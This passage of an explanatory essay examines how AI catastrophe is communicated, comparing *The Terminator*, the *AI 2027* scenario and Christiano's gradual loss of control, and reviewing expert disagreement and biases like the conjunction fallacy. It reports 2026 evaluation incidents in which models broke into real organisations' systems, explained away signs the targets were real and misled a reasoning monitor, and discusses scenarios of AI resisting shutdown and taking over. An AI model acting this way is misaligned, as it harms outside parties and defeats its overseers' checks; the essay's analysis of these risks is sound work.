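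Lifland also concedes that moving the arrival of superintelligence from 2027 to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story, so the team made few such changes. The forecasts of timing and speed mostly explain the team's reasoning and did not generate the plot. An error in the model therefore weakens the argument for the dates but may not require any change to the plot. The team later replaced one of the original graphs because it contained an error.

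Critics also say that the slowdown ending depends on luck. Lifland agrees, and the authors had always said that the ending was not a recommendation. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the files that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. The economy would still roughly double every year under the plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary.

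Other planners rely less on a single scenario. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose a set of AI scenarios for their diversity as well as their plausibility, so that officials can test a policy against each one. An official who cannot tell which future is coming may benefit more from a policy that works tolerably in all of them than from a very detailed account of one.

### Losing control without a takeover

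In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how an AI catastrophe could happen without a machine that plans it. In this scenario, people gradually lose influence because AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that matter. For example, a police force can more easily train a system to reduce *reported* crime than to make people safer. As the numbers improve, organisations hand over more decisions, and those that hold back fall behind. Eventually the numbers stop reflecting what is really happening, but by then few people understand the systems well enough to correct them, and nobody can do without them.

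This scenario has no villain and no obvious moment for a vote, which makes it hard to film and hard to monitor. A useful warning sign would be something like a widening gap between official measures and what people experience, but such gaps also arise without AI. The early stages could look uneventful. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, AI spreads into fields such as cybersecurity while "major incidents remain rare".

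The race ending of *AI 2027* is closer to this than its reputation suggests. People lose control about two and a half years before anyone dies, mostly by taking good advice. The difference is that Agent-4 and its successors intend the result.

| | *The Terminator* and its first sequel | *AI 2027*, race ending | Christiano's gradual scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat to its existence | The AI wants to keep growing and doing research, and people are in the way | No shared motive; many systems pursue measurable targets |
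| Route to power | The military hands it control of strategic defence | It gives good advice, lobbies and designs its own successor | Organisations hand over one decision after another |
| Robot bodies | Human-shaped killers hunt the survivors | Robots build factories, and drones kill the last survivors | None needed |
| Speed | 25 days from activation to war | Nearly three years from the first warnings to the killing | Gradual, with no clear turning point |
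| Competition between developers | One contractor; a hostile power in the background | An American company and a Chinese rival two months behind | Whoever holds back loses ground |
| What could have prevented it | Destroying one company's research | Two changed votes, then a good deal of luck | Better measures and shared restraint, early on |

### The dispute over the comparison

Most prominent writers on AI safety reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper, on the podcast *The Weeds* in 2021, called the idea of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" ridiculous. These critics complain that audiences learn to watch for hatred, a moment of awakening and metal bodies. Eden thinks it implausible that human traits would simply appear in a machine, and finds subtler and more rational AIs in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*. The website AISafety.info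 adds that humanoid killer robots would be inefficient.

A pseudonymous defender of the comparison, skluug, replies on the Effective Altruism Forum that the critics have misremembered the films. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat. In *Terminator 2*, it attacks after its panicked operators "try to pull the plug". Neither explanation involves hatred, which is a motive in other films, such as *The Matrix*. Skynet's behaviour is a fair example of what researchers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that a system has a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal is, because both help it reach that goal.

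The script supports skluug's account of Skynet's motive. But the complaint AISafety.info reports is about how popular culture sees Skynet, and quoting the dialogue can't show what viewers remember. The critics have a better case on consciousness. *Terminator 2* dates the disaster to the minute Skynet "becomes self aware", whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland tell readers who doubt that AI understands anything to substitute "behaves as if it understands", since the plot of their scenario works either way.

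Like film plots, *AI 2027* is full of robots. In its slowdown ending, the arrival of a real robot army makes the public more afraid of something like *The Terminator*. But the robots come after the AI has already gained enormous influence, so viewers who expect the danger to look like a robot would notice it too late.

The films barely show an arms race, though defenders also credit them with one. The soldier mentions people "on the other side", but no rival developer appears. Without a rival, it is hard to see why sensible people would carry on after a warning. In *AI 2027*, the committee's main reason for continuing is fear of losing to China. As skluug concedes, the films also hardly show an intelligence greater than ours, because there would be no story if the humans had no chance. Skluug therefore thinks the real danger would be "worse than Terminator".

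Avoiding comparisons with films can also cause mistakes. Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote an article arguing that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*. He drew on two scenarios from Christiano's essay, the gradual one and a more violent one in which AI systems seek influence and then fail together. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that it included control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He was unsure whether the misreading had led to the article's angle or resulted from it.

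For skluug, the main issue is honesty. If someone denies that AI risk is anything like the film, then describes machines that wipe out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood. That is a good argument for answering "partly, yes" when a stranger asks about the resemblance, but a poor one for using the film to decide what to do. The heroes of *Terminator 2* blow up a laboratory, and nothing in their story would help a committee member who has ambiguous evidence and a competitor two months behind.

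### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and these incidents provide a limited check on both views. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

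All four happened in the same kind of exercise. Testers asked a model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's public products, which is normal in such tests.

Anthropic's first explanation was that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. Under that explanation, the closest film would have been *WarGames*, in which a computer cannot tell a game from a war. After a longer investigation, Anthropic decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It instead found biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

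The evidence came partly from rerunning the worst case with altered clues. When the clues made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. In another incident, a model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the good behaviour may have been luck.

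These incidents mostly support the critics of the Terminator comparison. Anthropic found no sign of hatred or of any goal beyond the assigned task, and no robots were involved. The defenders' version fits only partly. The models did things their makers did not want, but they did not resist shutdown, coordinate with other copies or try to conceal their actions, and some tried to end the task. They were also not more powerful than the people running the tests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objects that the break-ins would not have happened without prompting. That is true, but the testers had asked for an attack on an invented target, and the models attacked real ones.

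These findings are limited because Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. The finding of no concealment also covers only the four cases, not a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that incident as unauthorised actions by a model that testers had deliberately connected to the internet. A model can also mislead its overseers without trying to hide anything. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

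*AI 2027* describes Agent-3 as misaligned but not an adversary, and Agent-4 as a system that deliberately works against its makers. The four incidents look much more like Agent-3's behaviour. In the story, each new model is more misaligned than the one before, but Anthropic's later tests suggest the opposite. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, the model behind the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation.

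## Why few people turn to expert scenarios

*AI 2027* is free to read online, and the AI Futures Project also offers a recording and a video, but most people have probably never opened it. Reading it takes time, and knowing more about the danger brings the reader little personal benefit. People who do read it soon discover that other experts disagree, and have few ways of telling who is right.

### Length and technical language

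*AI 2027* is a story that a patient reader can follow, but the forecasts behind it are harder to follow. The summary of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) discusses whether a trend is "superexponential as a function of effective compute" without explaining either term. *Effective compute* combines raw computing power with improvements in algorithms, and a *superexponential* trend is one in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

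The ideas themselves are often simple. The team's favourite method starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. Doubling that once brings them to twice their normal speed, and doubling it again brings them to three times. The forecasters extend this trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

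Many machine learning specialists are also unfamiliar with the vocabulary of AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning about their familiarity with various terms. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a basic idea in AI safety, compared with 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.

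### How hedges get lost

Careful forecasters give ranges and conditions, which are hard to remember and easy to drop. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

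The AI Futures Project relied heavily on this report when it shortened its forecasts that month. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which roughly matches the team's estimate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. If the true figure were at the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation would give less than 1.1, or hardly any acceleration.

Even well-informed people leave out the conditions attached to expert forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who follows AI for a living, introduces Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo disagrees with this description and expects instead that people will lose control of AI, and only if companies do not slow down substantially. News reports have made similar mistakes. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project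 had to explain in a post that it had never been confident of human-level AI in 2027 (summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*).

Popular accounts of forecasts can keep the caveats. 凤凰网 opened with Kokotajlo's fear, sadness and anger at the new forecast, but also told readers that the 80% figure was a very uncertain guess. It added that METR had removed from the public version its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the speedup.

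### Little to do and little to gain

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Companies and governments could do that, but a convinced reader can do little more than write to a politician or donate to a campaign.

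Films don't tell viewers what to do either, but people don't watch them for instructions. Studios also pay for trailers and posters to reach people who have never thought about AI. The AI Futures Project planned to spend thousands on prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but such prizes mainly reach people who have already read *AI 2027*.

People who skip expert scenarios may be behaving sensibly. *Rational ignorance* is the choice not to learn something because learning it would take more effort than the knowledge is worth to the person. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters gain little from studying the candidates, because one vote almost never decides an election.

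The argument applies strongly to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one better-informed citizen has a one in 100 million chance of changing the outcome and values their own survival at $10 million. The expected gain from being informed is ten cents, too little to justify an evening of reading. By contrast, someone who watches *The Terminator* enjoys the evening and picks up a picture of AI catastrophe without extra effort.

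The calculation assumes that people care only about themselves. If the citizen cared even a millionth as much about each of the world's 8 billion other people as about themselves, the expected gain would rise from ten cents to about $800. A student choosing a degree also has a personal reason to care when AI will be able to do office work. Rational ignorance is therefore a better explanation for why most people do not study AI risk than for why people who worry about humanity or their own careers do not.

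### What experts expected in late 2026

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

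Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that the evidence did not justify such confidence. Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about what would happen if AI systems did AI research with a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks better algorithms would probably produce better AI researchers, which would find still better algorithms, and that this would continue long enough to transform the technology. Erdil thinks this feedback could well fade much sooner.

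Paul Christiano, whose gradual scenario has no single villain, was more alarmed than Erdil. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) is hard to place on the same scale. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change, which is slower. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Their priority is to make society more resilient,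 and they regard alignment as only one of many defences.

Some scholars reject the term "artificial intelligence" itself. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that people who use it take advantage of their audience's familiarity with science fiction. If she is right, predictions of when superhuman "AI" will arrive don't refer to any specific technology.

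### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who cannot judge a question themselves could reasonably trust one expert over another. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence such a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

A novice can rarely judge the arguments directly, because most of the premises are *esoteric*: only specialists can tell whether they are true. But the novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and take this as a sign of greater expertise. A listener could try this test on Erdil and Kokotajlo, but it would probably not help much, because both men know the subject and Patel found that they agreed on far more than expected. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning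 the Novice/Expert Problem*, also objects that a well-prepared debater will seem more expert than a real expert who debates badly.

Goldman warns that a guru with a thousand obedient followers provides only one opinion, so counting experts is harder than it seems. Suppose an expert accepts a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The expert's agreement then doubles the odds that the claim is true. A second expert of the same quality who judges independently doubles them again. But a follower who always agrees with the first expert does so whether that expert is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of someone who goes along with the first expert 80% of the time, regardless of whether the claim is true.

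Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists many people who reconsidered their forecasts in response to METR's report during the alarm of November 2026. If they simply accepted its estimates, their views add little evidence to METR's own. Their views add more if they looked for errors and could have found them, but outsiders cannot fully check a judgment when METR removed the evidence for it from the public version. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions always holds.

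One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found it "very odd" that its co-authors publish different forecasts, and asked whether they were failing to persuade each other. By Goldman's reasoning, the disagreement is a mildly good sign, because people who disagree in public are not blind followers.

A novice cannot settle the matter by comparing credentials, since Christiano invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback and Erdil works at a leading laboratory. The appraisals of other experts depend on which experts the novice asks. One camp of Field's respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people might fail to control. The second camp knew more about the theory of AI safety, but the safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than other respondents about machine learning. A novice would have to decide which kind of knowledge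 matters more, which is part of what the experts disagree about.

Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But almost everyone in the AI debate has an interest. Erdil works for a company that sells AI, Christiano has joined OpenAI's board, and the AI Futures Project and Kapoor's new research organisation both need people to find their work important.

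Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Kokotajlo has such a record, having published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" as a history of the following years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*, so a cautious novice would want a second opinion.

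The group's later record is hard to score. In December 2025 it adopted a new model, which put full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one did, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). By August 2026 even the most aggressive version of its forecast gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be running at 1.7 times its old speed that November. If METR is right, the revised model did badly, while the original story was only about five months too slow.

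Novices will soon have more evidence for judging expert forecasters. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Anyone will be able to check these predictions in January 2028, but a forecaster's being right about video games is weak evidence that they are right about whether a superintelligent system would turn on people.

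Levy doubts that criteria like Goldman's can help someone who has no idea whom to trust. Scientists constantly rely on one another, and it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Levy argues that in practice people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts METR will find the AI Futures Project more credible, while someone who thinks the whole field exaggerates will see METR's report as another example of exaggeration.

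A novice does not always have to decide which expert is right. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan whether the chance of an explosion before 2029 is 20% or more than 50%. Their disagreement matters more for how drastic the plan should be, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

### Where experts and the public differ

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 1,110 members of the public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Overall, the experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging whether a development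 was good or bad. The two groups gave similar ratings to AI that diagnoses disease, but differed over AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions.

The gap between experts and the public could look very different with other experts. Field's survey asked respondents to rate the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry engineers 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated, but the difference is very large. AI academics in general may worry less than the public, while the people who write scenarios may not.

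### The deficit model and its critics

The *deficit model* holds that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks the facts, and will agree once it has them. Many complaints about films and AI risk assume something similar. Field applies the idea to experts, noting that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety concepts and recommending that communicators start with those concepts. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to study those concepts.

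Knowing more about AI does not consistently make people more or less worried about it. Dreksler and colleagues conclude that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about particular risks. A 2024 study cited by Brauner and colleagues found that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI was riskier. An earlier study of nanotechnology attributed part of the disagreement between experts and lay people to values. Similarly, two people can agree on how often an AI judge would make mistakes but disagree about whether a machine should sentence anyone.

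The sociologist Brian Wynne argued that lay people also know things that experts do not. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials expected the restrictions to last three weeks. Their scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does, but plants in the acid upland peat kept absorbing it, and the restrictions lasted for years. Farmers warned that an experiment on fenced plots would fail because hill sheep do badly in enclosures, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

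Lay knowledge of AI comes mainly from using it at work. One commenter asked Patel, "do you have a real job where you use this stuff", and said that daily use did not support Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and calls it naive to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. How much the commenter's experience counts depends on which experts are right. Nurses and office workers have some of the best evidence if Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations set the pace, but they can't see most of the evidence if the main question is how fast AI improves AI inside a few companies.

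Hilgartner (1990), in *The dominant view of popularization*, argues that no clear line separates genuine scientific knowledge from popularised versions of it. He rejects the usual picture, in which scientists create genuine knowledge, popularisers then simplify it, and any difference between the two versions is distortion. Because the line is unclear, experts can call a simplification distorted when they dislike it and let a convenient one pass, which protects their authority over what counts as the real science.

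*AI 2027* fits this criticism in one respect, because its authors chose the title that misled people about their dates. But when they corrected the news reports, they were not only defending their authority, because they had already published median forecasts that any reader could check the reports against.

Some answers are better than others, even if the criticisms of the deficit model are right. Goldman considers the extreme view that scientists' beliefs come from negotiation with one another and never from the facts. If that were true, scientific agreement would not be evidence of anything. Goldman also argues that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them, because creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions. Wynne and Hilgartner need not hold the extreme view, and Wynne's example works only because there was a right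 answer about the caesium. Some questions about AI are just as factual, such as whether models have improved faster since 2025. More technical knowledge could not settle others, such as whether people should ever hand power to a machine.

### Do people reject scenarios or never meet them?

Most of the public has probably never read an expert scenario such as *AI 2027*, which may reflect unfamiliarity rather than rejection. The surveys of where people learn about AI did not measure who had read one, but few people in the Polish survey named even popular science books, and specialists themselves have gaps in their knowledge of safety terms.

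Some people who know the general idea do reject it. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that human-beating AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures total 119%, so at least 19% agreed with both. These respondents seem to have accepted the danger as a subject for research but thought it too distant to matter now, much as the students in Budapest did.

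Long expert arguments can find an audience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 as an alternative to visions of superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they write that the earlier work's impact surprised them and that it quickly became the most influential thing either had done. They also warn that people committed to one view of AI struggle to understand another, so wider distribution alone would not stop readers from rejecting what they read.

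## How a story comes to feel like evidence

Many people can describe a machine revolt from memory, though most have never read an expert scenario. Psychologists have studied how such a memory could affect someone's judgment of the real danger. A vivid scene holds the viewer's attention and is remembered. When it later comes to mind easily, the viewer takes this as a sign that such things are likely. Eventually the viewer may forget that the idea came from a film. Experiments support each step to some degree, but most experiments used letters of the alphabet, lists of names or short stories, and some well-known results have held up poorly.

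### Absorption in a story

*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story, which makes people less likely to challenge its claims. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the founding experiments in 2000. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers were more likely to hold beliefs that matched the story, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. In another experiment, they asked 69 readers to mark anything that seemed false, and the more absorbed readers marked less. Telling people that a story was fiction generally changed neither their absorption nor their beliefs.

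Green and Brock tested whether absorption in a story makes readers agree with it, or whether readers who already agree find the story easier to enjoy. They gave some of their 258 readers instructions that made absorption harder, and those readers agreed with the story less. Other researchers have found similar but small effects. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard found a correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it, which corresponds to roughly 3% of the variation in those beliefs.

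### What comes to mind easily

People use the *availability heuristic* when they judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something is memorable for another reason. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) tested this with recorded lists of names, each with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged which sex had more names on the list, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

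Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because words beginning with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

The result was successfully replicated in 2016 with about 2,900 participants, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications. The explanation is less certain, because Tversky and Kahneman chose five atypical consonants. Most English consonants (12 of 20) are more common in first place than in third. Someone who knew only this would get all five letters wrong without recalling any words.

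Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested German speakers' judgments of how often a wider range of letters appear in first and second place in words. People typically produced words beginning with a given letter at least as easily as words with that letter in second place. If they had relied on availability, they should have judged first place more common for every letter, but their judgments mostly followed the true frequencies.

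Psychologists have also tried to separate the feeling of ease from the number of examples a person remembers. For instance, they asked people to list either a few or many examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those asked for many found it difficult and rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had more examples. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies, can fully explain 200 significant results of this kind. The only registered replication supports this argument.

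This criticism is a reason to doubt that a film makes disaster seem likely just by making it easy to picture. It does not undermine the experiment with famous names, since those listeners could have relied on how many names they remembered.

### From memorable to likely

There have been no AI catastrophes, so people can't judge how likely one is by counting past cases. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of such unique events by trying to construct a story that leads to them. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible, and a single compelling story can make it seem probable. They added, without testing it, that many readers must have felt an accidental nuclear war become more likely after watching a film about one.

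For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine one of the candidates winning. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who read about symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

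If people judge AI risks the same way, imagining a robot attack should make it seem more likely, while trying to imagine Christiano's gradual loss of control could make it seem less likely. But the students in both experiments had just imagined the event on request, and a film seen years ago may have a much weaker effect.

The usual evidence that media coverage distorts people's sense of risk is a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues. Americans overestimated deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and newspapers over-reported the same causes. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that used the same 41 causes. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries. People's estimates showed a matching bias only in the American data, and the three studies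 combined favoured there being no such bias by about seven to one.

The best predictor of people's estimates was how many cases they could recall among people they knew. Pachur suggests that people notice where an example comes from and discount those from the media. The Swiss participants counted examples from films and novels as well as the news, so this explanation applies to fiction too.

How people judge the danger from AI is less clear. Someone estimating deaths from heart disease can think of relatives and neighbours, but nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover. People might fall back on films, or they might take the lack of victims as a sign that the danger is small. Pachur also limits the finding to estimates of how often people die of something, and accepts that media coverage may still affect how much people worry.

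### Forgetting that the source was fiction

People can discount an idea from a film only if they remember where it came from. In 2003 Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave people short stories that contained claims about the world, some of them false. On a later general knowledge test, readers often gave the false answers, and many believed they had known them before the experiment. Marsh and Lisa Fazio found the effect again in 2006, and a general warning that fiction contains errors did not reduce it. Making readers press a key each time they noticed an error reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

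Films can have the same effect even when people have a better source. In 2009 Andrew Butler and colleagues had people study accurate history texts and watch clips from popular films that contradicted the texts on some points. When asked a week later what the texts had said, people often answered with the film's version. Warning them about the specific error before the clip greatly reduced this.

A message sometimes becomes more persuasive over time, which psychologists call the *sleeper effect*. The standard explanation is that people remember a claim longer than their reason to distrust it. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter tested for the effect in 2007 with 81 participants, some of whom read a story containing false claims. The story influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading. It also made them less sure of their beliefs at first, but their confidence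 was back to normal two weeks later.

The evidence for this growth is weaker than the evidence that people learn errors from stories. A 2020 meta-analysis by Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker found that stories were still more persuasive than other messages after a delay, but this does not show that their advantage grew.

Most of these experiments used small facts that readers had little reason to question. Few viewers of *The Terminator* will forget that Skynet is fictional. If the findings extend to this subject, which the experiments didn't test, viewers seem more likely to absorb a background assumption, such as the idea that machines become dangerous when they become conscious, and later feel that they have always known it.

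### More detail, less probability

The chance that two things are both true cannot be higher than the chance that either one alone is true (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman call this perhaps the simplest law of probability. People who break it commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

The best-known example is Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who was deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, reports that of 88 students, 89% thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each label fitted the description, and adding "feminist" made the label fit better.

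*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the conjunction fallacy on 1,032 people. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would match a given label. The average answer was about 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". The effect did not appear for James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, where the average was 18 for "Republicans" and 15 for "Republicans and artists". The fallacy is therefore real, but adding a detail that fits the description does not always produce it.

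Professional forecasters can make the same mistake. At a forecasting congress, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability. The invasion may have given them a reason for a break that the first group had not thought of. If so, the first group's estimate was still too low.

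People will pay more for narrower protection. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky describes, business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home. A separate group offered $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which included that flight.

A good story can mislead people about how likely an event is. Suppose an AI disaster requires five steps: a company builds a very capable system, the system acquires aims nobody intended, testers miss them, the company uses the system, and people fail to regain control. If each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Each step sounds probable, and each added detail may make the story feel more plausible, but the full sequence is about twice as likely not to happen as to happen.

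Suppose there are five independent routes to disaster, each 10% likely. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 41%. A story cannot convey this combined risk because it follows one route, and the events on that route will probably never happen.

| Number of steps or routes | Chance that every step happens, at 80% each | Chance that at least one route happens, at 10% each |
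|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% |
| 4 | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% |

According to research that Yudkowsky cites, people tend to overestimate the chance of a whole chain of events and underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. The last column is correct only if the routes are independent. If all five had the same cause and always happened together, the chance of at least one happening would still be 10%.

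Detailed expert scenarios have the same problem as films. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on far more than five steps. A reader who finds it convincing has probably overestimated the chance of that exact story, and may still underestimate the chance that people lose control of AI in some way. It is also a mistake to multiply the probabilities of the steps, get a tiny number and conclude that AI is safe, because that number is the probability of only one story. As Tversky and Kahneman warned, a compelling scenario can also make other outcomes harder to think of. This applies to the people who write scenarios as well as their readers.

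Reassuring stories can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says a technology is safe because of safeguards A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could be fatal. If each safeguard is 80% likely to hold, given that the others have held, the chance that all five hold is again only 33%.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

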